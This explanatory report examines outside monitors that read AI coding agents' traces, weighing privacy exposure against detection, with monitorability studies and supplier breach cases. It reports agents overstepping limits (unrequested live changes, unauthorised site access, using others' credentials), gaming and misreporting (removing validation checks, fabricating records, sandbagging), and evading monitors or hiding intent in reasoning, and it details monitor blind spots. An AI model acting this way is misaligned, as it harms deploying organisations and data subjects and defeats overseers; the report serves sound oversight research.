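# Letting an outside monitor read AI agents' traces: privacy, trust and deployment models

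## What does an outside monitor of AI agents read, and whose trust is at stake?

An AI agent is software in which a language model works through a task on its own, choosing one action after another until the task is finished. Besides returning text, as a chatbot does, it runs commands, opens files and sends requests to other systems, typically with the permissions of the person who started it. Each of these actions is called a tool call. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex work this way on an engineer's machine.

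An agent's trace is the record of its session. It includes the agent's instructions, the messages, the tool calls with their results, and whatever part of the model's reasoning the software exposes. That reasoning text is called the chain of thought, and providers often show customers only a summary of it. A monitor is software that reads traces, during the session or afterwards, and flags or blocks harmful behaviour. Most monitors send pieces of the trace to a grading model, which is a language model that returns a score or a verdict.

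Outsiders get access to data in two settings. In the more common one, a company or public body that uses agents in its own work (the deploying organisation) buys a monitor from another company (the monitor vendor). In the other, an AI developer, meaning a company that trains frontier models, lets independent assessors read its internal records. These assessors sometimes work inside the company as embedded evaluators. In both settings, data may cross a trust boundary, meaning that people or systems outside the owner's control handle it.

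### One session at a health insurer

Suppose an engineer at a health insurer asks a coding agent why the claims system has rejected so many claims this week. The insurer licenses the software from a supplier and must keep its code confidential. The agent opens a log, runs a diagnostic script, works out a likely cause and changes a setting on the live system, although the engineer asked only for an explanation.

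| What happens | What the trace then holds | Whose interest it touches |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | The insurer's standing instructions, with names of internal systems and rules on what the agent may touch | Insurer |
| The engineer types the request | The question, the engineer's account name, and a remark that Tuesday's release may be to blame | Engineer, insurer |
| The agent opens the log | Several hundred lines with patients' names, membership numbers and refused treatments | Patients; the insurer, which answers for the data |
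| The agent runs the script | The command and its output, including the database password | Insurer; every patient in the database |
| The agent reads the claims rules | Part of the supplier's source code | Supplier |
| The agent reasons about a fix | A chain of thought that uses one patient's claim as its example and attributes the fault to the supplier's update | That patient; supplier |
| The agent changes the setting | The command, the old and new values, and the account behind the change | Insurer; engineer; patients whose claims the setting decides |

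A monitor should catch the printed password and the change nobody asked for. Most of the sensitive material in the table is irrelevant to both.

The password is probably the most ordinary of these lines. *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills* (2026) covers 17,022 skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that people add to agents, and reports security issues in 520 of them. Debug printing accounted for 73.5% of the vulnerable patterns, because agent frameworks give the model whatever a program prints.

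Once a password is in a session, it tends to spread. Khan and K S (2026), in *Soei*, searched the raw logs of 45 real coding sessions and found credential-like strings in 1,326 records from 16 of the sessions. People had typed 44 of those records as prompts. The rest were the agent's own messages and the arguments it passed to tools. Only 208 of the matches were high-confidence, and those contained just five distinct tokens, so much of the total is repetition. All 45 sessions came from one developer using one product, so they show that this happens in everyday work but not how often it happens to other people.

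### How the monitor gets its copy

Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, has built in a way for other programs to monitor it. Its *Hooks reference* describes hooks, which are points in a session where Claude Code sends another program a description of what is happening. One hook fires when the user submits a prompt, another before a tool call, and another after the call succeeds. The hook before a tool call includes the tool's name and input, so the receiving program gets the whole command and can refuse it. That program can be a script on the same machine or a web service elsewhere.

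Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide to the monitor of that name, describes how the monitor then checks a command. Fixed rules allow familiar safe commands and block familiar dangerous ones. If no rule applies, a small, fast model scores the command. If the case is still doubtful, a larger model reads more of the transcript, along with the engineer's recent approvals and refusals, and then allows the command, denies it or asks the engineer. Alongside these blocking monitors, trailing monitors review a stretch of the session in the background for problems that no single command would reveal, such as an agent drifting off its task.

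In the insurer's case, the blocking monitor would largely skip the log, because Watcher by default automatically approves tools that only read files and doesn't grade those calls. The patients' names would presumably still be in the part of the transcript that a trailing monitor reads later, so an ungraded tool call can still expose patient data to a grading model.

Some traces contain much less than this. Under OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, part of an open standard for recording what software does, a record normally contains the type of operation and the model's name, but includes the model's instructions and the chat history only if someone opts in. Commercial products may store far more. Grafana Labs' *Data handling and privacy* lists system prompts, input and output messages, tool calls and their results among the data its agent-monitoring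 service keeps. A trace that contains less exposes fewer people, but it also gives a monitor less to judge by.

### Who handles the trace

The insurer might think of this as an arrangement between itself and a vendor. The full list of parties is longer:

- The insurer, as deploying organisation, holds the files that the agent reads and usually a copy of the session.
- The agent's model provider receives everything the model reads. OVHcloud's *Protect sensitive data from AI agents with a redaction proxy* warns that any prompt from a coding agent could carry passwords or customer identifiers.
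- A gateway may sit in between. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) announced a link between Watcher and Aperture, a product of the networking company Tailscale that collects agent logs from across an organisation in real time.
- The monitor vendor stores and analyses the trace if it hosts the monitor, and may see little of it if the insurer does the hosting.
- The monitor's own model provider runs the grading model. Watcher's default graders need access to models from both Anthropic and Google, even when the customer hosts the rest.
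- A cloud host owns the machines on which the vendor or the insurer keeps all this.
- Alerting and sign-in tools get smaller pieces. A Watcher alert in Slack, the workplace chat service, gives the type of problem, the user, the agent and a link to the session.

The last item puts the engineer's name in a chat channel next to a security finding, although the agent printed the password.

Sending a trace to a grading model may add little exposure when the same company also serves the agent's model, because that company has already seen the trace. Otherwise, each additional company brings different staff, different rules on how long data is kept, and possibly another country's law. OVHcloud points out that some countries let authorities request data from the providers they govern. OVHcloud sells European hosting, so it has an interest in saying this, but customers can check the point against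 any provider's location.

The insurer may also lack parts of its own record. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop of thirty experts in Valencia. They note that one agent may combine a base model, plug-ins, stored memory and other agents from different contributors, and that another company may hold the logs a supervisor needs.

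The insurer chooses its vendor and signs a contract. The patients in the log chose none of these companies, and the engineer probably didn't either, so they depend on the insurer having chosen well.

### Why let an outsider in at all

According to *When AI agents slip the leash* in The Indian Express, OpenAI disclosed from 23 September 2026 that its agents had gained unauthorised access to Australian and US government websites, among others, and told over 100 organisations about possible unauthorised activity. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) describes a smaller case from the same disclosures, in which an agent that already had the right data uploaded it to a public website just to get a link it could cite.

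People can't read everything that agents do. Apollo Research argues that human attention becomes the bottleneck once a company runs hundreds of agents. This supports some kind of automated monitoring, which the agents' makers already offer. Claude Code has an auto mode and Codex has an auto-review mode, and both reduce how many approvals an engineer must give.

Apollo Research, which sells an outside monitor, argues that a separate monitor suits the many companies that use more than one agent, because a security team can define its rules once and apply them to both Claude Code and Codex. It also argues that built-in monitors have blind spots, because they use models from the same company as the agent, and a model may miss mistakes that other models from that company make. Apollo reports, without giving figures, that GPT models tend to be too suspicious and Claude models too trusting of their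 own reasoning. In *Announcing Watcher Live*, the company claims, based on its own numbers, that its product catches 93% of high-severity failures with under 1% false alarms on harmless tool calls.

An outside monitor is also more independent, because its vendor doesn't share the supplier's commercial reason to find the agent safe. But the separation is only partial. Apollo Research works with teams at Anthropic and OpenAI to fit Watcher to their built-in features, Watcher accesses Claude Code through Anthropic's hooks, and its default graders come from Anthropic and Google.

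The insurer could do all of this without letting an outsider read its traces, by running the vendor's software on its own systems with its own rules and a mix of grading models. An outside reader adds experience of how agents fail elsewhere and, when an AI developer is being examined, a judgement that doesn't come from the developer.

### Trust in the record

A reader's judgement of an agent can be no more reliable than the trace it is based on. Bühler and colleagues describe the usual record as a series of steps, each with a thought, an action and a result. The smallest unit in this record is a single action, so if an agent runs a script that reads private keys and uploads them, the record shows one command but not the files or the destination. The same problem applies to the insurer's diagnostic script. The trace contains whatever the script printed, but if the script had also sent the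 patient log to the supplier, the trace might not show it.

Bühler and colleagues add that such a record is evidence only to the extent that the agent cooperates, since it contains what the agent reports about itself. Some model providers also encrypt the reasoning they return, so a monitor can read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. Checking only the finished work can also miss what the agent did along the way. Bühler's team ran a coding agent three times on each of 77 tasks and recorded its activity at the operating-system level. Among the tasks where all three runs passed their tests, they found activity unrelated to the task in 18% of cases.

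Someone, or the agent itself, might also alter the record. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) assumes that attackers cannot delete or modify recorded events. That is reasonable in an experiment, but an organisation deploying agents has to make it true. Chetan Arora of Monash University told The Indian Express that an agent editing its own activity logs is one of the things current monitoring is particularly likely to miss.

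Monitoring can also fail for mundane reasons. Anthropic warns that Claude Code writes its transcript file with a delay, so a monitor that reads the file mid-session may miss the latest messages. Users can switch hooks off unless an administrator installed them centrally. If a hook that calls a web address fails, Claude Code goes ahead with the action by default.

The insurer bears much of the loss if the agent does damage, so it has good reason to give its monitor an accurate record. But an AI developer that lets in an evaluator both keeps the records and has a stake in what the evaluator reports, so the evaluator must ask whether the developer left something out.

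### The traceability paradox

To hold anyone responsible for an agent's mistake, somebody has to be able to reconstruct it, which requires logging who used the agent and keeping some of the data that passed through it. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox because the same logs can amount to surveillance and erode the privacy the system should protect. Their example is a medical agent capable of catastrophic error, which must be open to audit even though the audit trail may contain intimate details about patients. They also worry that other parties with access to the data will put it to new uses. They think engineering alone can't resolve the conflict, because somebody has to weigh accountability against the loss of privacy.

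"Paradox" may be a little strong. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers an agent that returns the wrong customer's records. To detect the error, a reader must know whether the records belong to the customer in the request, but not necessarily who that customer is. The same is largely true of the insurer's production setting. The request, the command and the insurer's rules are enough to show that the agent overstepped, without any patient's name.

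But Xu and colleagues built the workflows and planted the errors themselves, so they knew what kinds of fault to look for. A monitor also has to catch misbehaviour that nobody predicted, and it is hard to know beforehand which details will be evidence of it. If the insurer's agent had changed the setting so that one patient's claim would go through, an investigator would first need that patient's name.

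## How much does a monitor need to see to catch misbehaviour?

An organisation can send its monitor anything from a list of timestamps to the entire session. Each addition exposes more data, but whether it helps the monitor depends on the kind of misbehaviour the monitor is looking for.

### Five levels of access

The table applies five levels of monitor access to the insurer's case, in which a coding agent printed a database password and changed a live setting although the engineer had asked only for an explanation.

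| Level | What the monitor receives | What it could catch at the insurer | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata only | Which tools the agent used, when, and under whose account | That the agent opened a log and later edited a setting | Whether anyone had allowed this; the printed password |
| Tool calls | The commands, with their inputs and results | The password; the old and new values of the setting | That nobody had asked for the change |
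| Full transcript | Also the insurer's instructions, the engineer's messages and the agent's replies | That the change went beyond the request; a closing reply that fails to mention it | Why the agent did it; a bad decision that left no mark on its actions |
| Chain of thought | Also the agent's written reasoning | Whether the agent misread the request or knowingly exceeded it | Reasoning that the model never wrote down, or that it misreported |
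| Model internals | The model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the values it computes while running | Signs of a harmful tendency that this session never triggered | Whatever researchers can't yet interpret |

Metadata shows that the agent read the claims log, but not that the read was unauthorised, because the record would look the same if an engineer had asked for it. Metadata is still enough to catch some failures, such as an agent that repeats one command for an hour or opens ten thousand files for a task that concerns one. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* (Solozobov, 2026) points out that even logs complete enough to replay an automated decision often lack the information a reviewer needs to judge whether the decision was appropriate. The argument is analytical and grew out of fraud detection, but it applies well to the insurer.

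The input and result of a tool call expose very different amounts of private data. The input contains the command that changed the setting, while the result contains the password and several hundred lines about patients. If the insurer sent only the inputs, it would hide nearly all the patients from the monitor, but the monitor would also miss the password.

To identify an action as unauthorised, a monitor also needs to see what the agent was allowed to do, which here means seeing the engineer's request and the insurer's standing rules. Neither contains patient data, so the levels aren't strictly ordered by sensitivity. The insurer could send both with the tool inputs and withhold the tool results.

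An agent's reasoning helps to explain actions that the monitor can already see. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI describes an agent that disabled security alerts because it thought a user's instruction not to send Slack messages covered monitoring notifications. The action alone looks like sabotage, but the request and the reasoning together show that the agent misread the instruction, which calls for a different remedy. The same post lists models that used other people's credentials, removed validation checks that blocked their progress, and fabricated replacement records without telling the user. A monitor could catch the use of credentials from tool calls and a list of who owns which credentials. To catch the fabricated records, it would probably need the tool results and the agent's reply to the user.

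### Catch rates with and without the reasoning

In March 2025, OpenAI published work on monitoring reasoning models for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing the task. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) cites that work for its warning that if a developer penalises a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, the model may learn to hide its intentions while continuing to misbehave. In December 2025, OpenAI published a study of monitorability, meaning how easily a monitor can detect a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's later system cards, the safety documents it publishes with each model, build on that study.

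These system cards compare a monitor that sees only actions, one that sees only reasoning, and one that sees everything. Davies and Bearman, who write for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, call the gain from adding the reasoning "uplift". They argue that efforts to keep reasoning readable are justified only if there is some uplift. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all now report such comparisons, but their tasks and measures differ too much for the results to be compared directly.

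*Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), by the non-profit evaluator METR, gives figures from outside the AI developers. METR gave agents one of six ordinary main tasks, such as a programming exercise, and one of nine side tasks to complete without attracting attention. The monitor read the main task and the transcript, then estimated the probability that the agent was doing something else. METR set the alarm threshold so that 5% of innocent runs would trigger it.

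| Agent | Reasoning available to the monitor | Caught without reasoning | Caught with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning effort | Raw | 52% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Summarised | 72% | 78% |

These are averages across monitors, and they count only runs in which the agent completed its side task. METR corrected them in July 2026. Earlier versions, including the original post, overstated the gain for GPT-5 as more than 50 percentage points. The smaller gain for Claude may be due to the summaries, or to monitors already catching most of its runs without them. METR couldn't separate the two explanations, and it warns against comparing the two agents because the sets of runs differ.

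The best monitors caught nearly every run in which the side task was long and took many visible steps. They tended to fail when the agent did most of the work in its reasoning and left only a short note, and METR doubts that anyone could expect a monitor to catch those runs without seeing the reasoning. The insurer's agent changed a setting, which a monitor can see in the transcript. If the agent had instead quietly given the engineer a worse diagnosis than it was capable of, the transcript might contain nothing to object to.

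METR calls the work early-stage. The task set is small, and few of the agents made much effort to hide what they were doing. A 5% false-alarm rate would also be hard to manage, since a company with 1,000 harmless sessions a day would get 50 false alarms a day.

### More information can make a monitor worse

The research group Aether tested whether monitors do best when they see everything (*How does information access affect LLM monitors*, 2026). It compared four kinds of monitor in three test environments covering office assistance, software engineering and machine learning. One saw only the agent's actions, another only its reasoning, and a third both. For the fourth, a model read the whole session and picked out suspicious excerpts, and then a model scored the session using only those excerpts and a description of the task.

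The two-step method performed best in seven of the eight pairings of a monitor model with an environment, and the monitor that saw everything performed best in the other. The monitor that saw only actions performed worst in five. Aether counted everything except tool calls as reasoning, so its action-only monitor saw less than METR's monitors did when METR hid the reasoning.

Aether's explanation is that agents often mentioned the side task openly in their reasoning, and the monitor then treated the task as something the user had requested. The monitor had access to the user's actual instructions throughout. An agent's reasoning also serves to justify its actions, and a monitor can accept that justification too easily. The problem was worse with smaller monitor models. All the sessions came from models that are now old, and most were far shorter than a long coding session today. Aether doesn't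 yet recommend the two-step method for practical use.

The final judge did better with less to read, but the extracting model still had to read the whole session. The insurer would gain privacy only if it ran the extracting model on its own systems and sent the vendor nothing but the excerpts. Aether got its best results by pairing a cheap extracting model with a stronger judge, which would suit such a split. But it didn't test the method as a privacy measure, and an excerpt can still contain a patient's name.

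In *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026) deliberately left out reasoning and built monitors that read only user messages, tool calls and outputs. They argue that written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its decision, may become illegible, and may not be produced at all by future models. On 7,500 test sessions in five software environments, half of them containing a harmful side task, the monitors detected a meaningful signal. The side tasks were deliberately blatant, such as adding a hidden administrator account, and the team excluded the roughly 49% of side-task runs in which the agent failed to finish the job. The results are decent evidence that actions are enough to catch serious harm that succeeds, but much weaker evidence about subtle or abandoned attempts.

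### Reasoning became harder to monitor in 2026

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it reported that the model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. Forkast reports that the measure of this control rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. The overview also reports that, in tests that pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability" at most output lengths. The decline therefore affects even monitors that see both the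 model's actions and its reasoning.

OpenAI notes, however, that most of this evidence comes from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, and that it found no sign of messages hidden inside innocent-looking text. It also reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra drew about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. This difference is hard to interpret, because a model can draw fewer flags either because it behaves better or because monitors see less of what it does.

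Davies and Bearman report similar concerns at other developers. Anthropic has raised them about its most powerful models. Google DeepMind called Gemini 4 Argon "more challenging" to monitor than past models, though it still found the model's reasoning legible. Press reports attribute Astra's decline to a design that lets the model do more of its reasoning without writing it out, but OpenAI has not fully confirmed this.

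Reading agents' reasoning is still useful. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an evaluation. OpenAI has said that its chain-of-thought monitor would probably have caught them if it had been running. But a monitor that relies on reasoning alone can become less effective with the next model release, and OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond the chain of thought.

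### Reasoning that never reaches the customer

Model providers often withhold or summarise an agent's reasoning, so the insurer may not be able to choose whether its monitor reads it. Davies and Bearman consider two of the providers' reasons legitimate: competitors could train their own models on the text, and a chain of thought sometimes contains dangerous information that the final answer leaves out. But a summary can omit the one sentence that would have revealed the misbehaviour, and a monitor that sees only the summary can't check what was left out.

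Even a specialist evaluator depends on the provider for access to raw reasoning. METR got GPT-5's through a collaboration with OpenAI, which asked it to use only OpenAI's models to monitor those transcripts. The access was also incompatible with zero data retention, a contract term under which the provider doesn't store prompts and outputs after answering, so METR used only tasks that were already public. If the insurer's provider also ruled out zero data retention, the insurer would have to choose between showing its monitor the reasoning and keeping patients' data out of the provider's storage.

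Providers can also change what they expose from one model to the next. Aether notes that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed users its full reasoning, while METR had only summaries for the later Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company that configures its own agent can at least switch to a model with visible reasoning. It has less control when the agent belongs to an outside supplier and runs on the supplier's systems. If the insurer's software supplier used its own agent to process claims, the insurer could ask to see the agent's reasoning but couldn't make the supplier share it. The supplier might not have the raw text either.

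The provider may therefore see more than the customer's monitor. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company now monitors all of Astra's tool use in external deployment, with a system modelled on its internal one. The internal system reads chains of thought, so presumably the external one does too. If so, the company with the fullest view also has a commercial interest in its model looking safe. Davies and Bearman want developers to give raw reasoning to qualified third parties, such as embedded evaluators and governments, but an ordinary customer's monitor would not obviously qualify.

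### The argument for going deeper

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) makes the general case for giving auditors more access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a system and study its outputs. White-box access adds the weights, the internal computations and the ability to retrain the model. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access to documentation, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test results.

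Critics of black-box auditing argue that a model accepts too many possible inputs to test them all, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and will miss rare failures. Auditors also can't examine components separately, for instance to find out whether a model is safe or merely has a good filter in front of it. A developer that knows the tests can fix the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors can't rely on the model's explanations of its own decisions either, since these are often unfaithful.

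Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that flatters users by adapting to their politics. Black-box tests can find cases of this, but they can't rule out others. If an auditor looked inside the model and found no representation of whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model doesn't do this, because it can't adapt to something it doesn't represent. Casper and colleagues admit that such methods are imperfect and that nobody has yet scaled them up to a thorough analysis of large models. Apollo Research (2026) adds a more recent reason for white-box access, which is that models can increasingly tell when they are being tested and may behave better during tests.

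*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. Black-box audits reflect how the system behaves in practice, work on any kind of model, and avoid some of the risks of stronger access. The paper leaves open when an auditor needs more access, so it contradicts Casper and colleagues less than the titles suggest.

I think much of Casper's argument doesn't apply to a monitor that reads traces, because the monitor judges what an agent has just done rather than searching for failures that might happen someday. The insurer doesn't need the model's weights to learn that a setting changed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research co-wrote both the Casper paper and the Storf study of monitors that see no reasoning, and the two are consistent because an auditor and a monitor have different jobs. The argument for outside-the-box access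 does still apply, because a monitor can't recognise an unauthorised change without outside information such as the insurer's rules and permissions.

Casper and colleagues also conclude that interpreting an audit requires knowing what access the auditor had. Similarly, a monitor's advertised catch rate means little unless the vendor says what the monitor could see during testing.

### When more access is worth it

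Data minimisation is the principle that an organisation should hand over only the personal data a purpose requires. For monitoring, this means the insurer should add a level of access only where it changes what the monitor catches.

By that test, the request and the rules are clearly worth sending, because the monitor can use them to tell whether a recorded change was authorised. Tool results are worth sending if the insurer wants the monitor to catch leaked passwords and cannot search for them itself. Raw reasoning is worth sending for GPT-5, where it cut the share of runs the monitor missed from 48% to 20%. The case for summarised reasoning is weaker, because METR's six-point gain for Claude comes from a small experiment. A deploying organisation can rarely get model internals from a commercial provider, and none of these experiments suggests that its monitor would need them. The case for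 both reasoning and internals is much stronger for an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is hiding an ability.

It is hard to predict what a monitor will have to catch, and the test also needs a measure of how much privacy is lost when a monitor sees more. The experiments by METR, Aether and Storf's team don't provide one, because they used artificial tasks that put no real patient's or customer's privacy at risk.

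The insurer could try to avoid the choice by sending little at first and releasing the rest of a session only when something looks wrong. That would protect most patients' privacy most of the time. But the monitor would never see the rest of a session whose tool inputs look harmless, and the extra information would have mattered most in those sessions. Reviewing a random sample of sessions in full would find some of them, but it would also expose patients' information in sessions where the agent did nothing wrong.

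## What can go wrong when agent traces leave the organisation?

If the insurer sends its monitor vendor the whole session, the vendor also receives the password, the patients' details and the supplier's code. A thief could do damage with any of these. People with legitimate access can also cause harm by reading the trace, copying it, keeping it too long or using it for a new purpose.

### Passwords that open other systems

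The log in the insurer's trace identifies only the patients whose claims appear in it, but the database password opens the records of every patient the insurer has and works until someone changes it.

The security company Dragos tested how quickly thieves use such passwords. Between July and November 2026, its researchers sent AI providers nearly two million prompts containing fake passwords, keys and web links, according to Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* explains that each secret went into one request to one provider. Anyone who used a secret must therefore have got it from that request.

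Thieves took a couple of hundred keys to accounts on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They tested some within hours and used them for tens of thousands of requests. They looked for stored files and more passwords, and added their own user accounts to keep their access. Replacing a stolen key is not enough after an attack like this, because the intruder may already have another way in.

Dragos tested companies that host language models; it did not test monitor vendors. But a monitor has to send trace content to a grading model, and a vendor that rents a cheap model through a middleman would depend on the same kind of host. HD Moore, who led the experiment, recommends that organisations run models themselves where they can and otherwise deal directly with a major provider.

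Thieves also want API keys, which let software use a paid service at the key owner's expense. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) describes two companies whose keys leaked from platforms for building AI applications. The security company Wiz found that someone tested each key with a single query within 30 minutes. Heavy use began on the fourth day in one case and after seven days in the other. The first case involved about 800,000 calls in 30 hours. The usage in both cases combined would have cost more than $100,000 at list prices.

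Those keys came from the platforms' stored settings, not from traces, but a stolen key works the same wherever the thief found it. The delay suggests that a company can avoid most of the bill by replacing a leaked key the same day. It has much less time to protect a database, since a thief may need only one login to copy it.

### Many customers' records in one place

If a monitoring vendor stores traces for a hundred companies, an intruder may be able to reach all of the traces through one break-in. In each of the following cases, outsiders took, or could have taken, the kind of text that a trace contains, although none of the cases involves a company that sells agent monitoring as such.

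ENTER.CO's *OpenRouter expulsa a tres proveedores de IA por filtrar prompts y claves* reports that an outsider downloaded samples of stored customer prompts from Together AI, which hosts language models, after an AI coding agent exposed a credential for one of the company's code repositories. Customers had sent the prompts to three models in June and July 2026. The report doesn't give the number of prompts or customers.

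ENTER.CO names Together AI as one of three hosts that OpenRouter, a middleman between developers and model hosts, removed after the Dragos experiment. At Phala, the second host, an attacker compromised a server that was handling customers' requests on 21 and 22 October, and possibly until 8 November. Novita, the third, misconfigured its routing and for more than five months sent some requests to the company that developed the model. Network Security Magazine's *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* says that neither OpenRouter nor Dragos named the three hosts, so the link between these disclosures and the removals rests on other press reports.

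A company can also expose its records without any attack. 302.ai, which sells access to many models through one account, left 17.6 million files in online storage that anyone could open. Cybernews' *This AI aggregator leaked nearly 18 million files* reports that the files included over 144,000 chat logs, some with home addresses and birth dates, and conversations from a manufacturer's customer-support chatbot. The outlet's researchers found no evidence that anyone malicious had copied the files. According to TechRadar's *Security breach at AI aggregator exposes over 18 million files*, the researchers found the storage in early August 2026 and saw it closed a month later. It is not known how long the storage had been open before they found it.

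Researchers have also found two flaws in LangSmith, a widely used platform on which companies store and study their agents' traces. Miggo Security reported one of them to LangChain, which makes LangSmith, on 1 December 2025. If a logged-in user visited a malicious web page, their browser would send the attacker a session token, a temporary proof of login. The attacker then had five minutes to use the token to enter the account and read its trace history, including customer records and source code that agents had retrieved. LangChain fixed the flaw that month and reported no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

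The Hacker News (2025) describes the other flaw, which LangChain fixed in November 2024 and researchers made public in June 2025. Anyone could publish a ready-made agent on LangChain's public hub that secretly connected users to the model through the publisher's own server. That server would receive every prompt, uploaded file and API key from people who tried the agent. The Hacker News names no victims. Both flaws put trace content within an attacker's reach, but no theft through either is known.

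### Two incidents at METR

METR, a non-profit evaluator, holds confidential material from AI developers, including their models' hidden reasoning. In August 2026, it published an account of two security incidents from earlier that year (METR, 2026).

In March, a METR researcher was running agents on a personal cloud machine through a dashboard that an AI had written. A flaw silently disabled the dashboard's Google login check and left the system open to the internet for several days. An attacker found it and told an agent to reveal its API key. Over three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits that the model's developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice because its evaluations routinely use very large amounts of computing, and nobody could set a spending limit on the key. The key worked only for publicly available models, and the researcher had no access to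 sensitive data.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, perhaps to get access to frontier models. The attackers probed its public systems, using agents to automate much of the search, and tried to trick staff into revealing their logins. Around the same time, METR's public transcript viewer had a bug that would have let an outsider query unpublished evaluation data. METR meant the database to contain only results from non-sensitive models, but some sensitive model data had accidentally got into it. An independent researcher found and reported the bug. The attackers had tried the same part of the site in passing, but METR found no sign that they discovered the bug or read any non-public data.

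METR believes that nobody accessed sensitive information in either incident, and it reached that conclusion with help from an outside security consultant. It calls both near-misses. The May incident is more relevant to an AI developer that lets an evaluator take traces away, because the exposed database included the kind of material that developers share in confidence. The exposure happened because METR had put data in the wrong database and connected that database to a public website, so no sophisticated attack was needed. METR took the faulty feature offline during its first response, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug.

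### What breaches of similar suppliers can tell us

Other break-ins hit companies in a similar position to a monitor vendor, but exposed something other than traces.

Braintrust is the closest of these to an outside monitor, because it sells tracing and evaluation for AI systems. SecurityWeek's *AI Firm Braintrust Prompts API Key Rotation After Data Breach* reports that in May 2026 intruders got into one of its AWS accounts, which probably gave them the API keys that customers had stored with it. Braintrust confirmed one affected customer, and three more reported suspicious jumps in their use of AI models. Braintrust told all its customers to replace their keys. Jaime Blasco of Nudge Security told SecurityWeek that every such tool "becomes a credential warehouse". His company sells security products, so he has an interest in the warning, but it fits what happened at Braintrust well enough.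 A monitor vendor that pays for its own grading models could avoid holding such keys.

Mixpanel measured how people used the website where developers manage their OpenAI accounts. On 9 November 2025 it learned that an attacker had copied a set of customer data. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that the attacker got in through a fraudulent text message. According to OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025), the data included names, email addresses, approximate locations and account identifiers, but no prompts, passwords or API keys. OpenAI did not say how many people were affected, but it later clarified that they included a limited number of ChatGPT users. OpenAI stopped using Mixpanel.

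In August 2025, thieves stole access tokens from Drift, a chat tool owned by Salesloft. Drift used the tokens to connect to its customers' other systems, so the thieves could get into those systems too. Elastic, a software company that used Drift, found that the thieves might have been able to read one of its email inboxes. A few of the emails contained credentials that might still have worked, and Elastic warned the customers concerned.

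These cases are good evidence that intruders get into companies that handle data for many customers, often by methods unrelated to AI. They also suggest that customers can't count on getting the details quickly, since OpenAI received the affected data 16 days after Mixpanel became aware of the attack. The damage depends heavily on what the supplier holds. A breach at a vendor that hosts full traces could expose every prompt in them, while Mixpanel held no prompts.

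The known incidents are much weaker evidence of how often tracing companies lose traces. Nobody has published how many such companies there are and how many have had break-ins, and the known incidents exclude any that were not discovered or disclosed. Wiz counted at least 14 AI development platforms that reported security incidents in October and early November 2026, which suggests that attackers are currently seeking out this kind of supplier. But in several of those cases the attackers wanted keys that would give them free use of AI models, and attackers with that aim might ignore the transcripts. None of these cases shows how common it is for attackers to want the transcripts instead, for example to blackmail a health insurer.

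### People who are allowed to read the trace

Skyflow's *Every Agent Trace is a Potential Data Leak* (2026) describes a hypothetical engineer investigating why a lending agent gave a customer the wrong answer. She finds the bug in ninety seconds, but by then she has also read the customer's address, income and credit score, and a remark about a recent divorce. The lender had kept these details in separate systems with separate permissions, but the trace made them all visible to anyone allowed to debug the agent.

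The scenario is invented, and Skyflow benefits from the concern it raises because it sells software that replaces identities in traces with coded references. The mechanism is still plausible for a monitor. Somebody has to check whether an alert is correct, and if the vendor does this, its staff will read customers' sessions, including those in which a false alarm was raised and the agent had done nothing wrong.

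In the Dragos experiment, several resellers on a marketplace for AI models could use standard logging features to view and keep customers' prompts. Moore concluded that some of them passed data to people who then tried the planted credentials. A security company with a reputation to protect is probably more careful than a reseller in an open marketplace, but in either case the customer can't see who reads the text.

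### Copies that outlive their purpose

Skyflow also notes that a trace rarely stays in one place. An engineer may copy it into a set of test cases, queue it for people to label, or use it to train a model. Alerts create smaller copies in chat tools and email. The Elastic case shows the risk of these copies, because the thieves may have been able to read working credentials in an inbox without getting into the systems the credentials belonged to.

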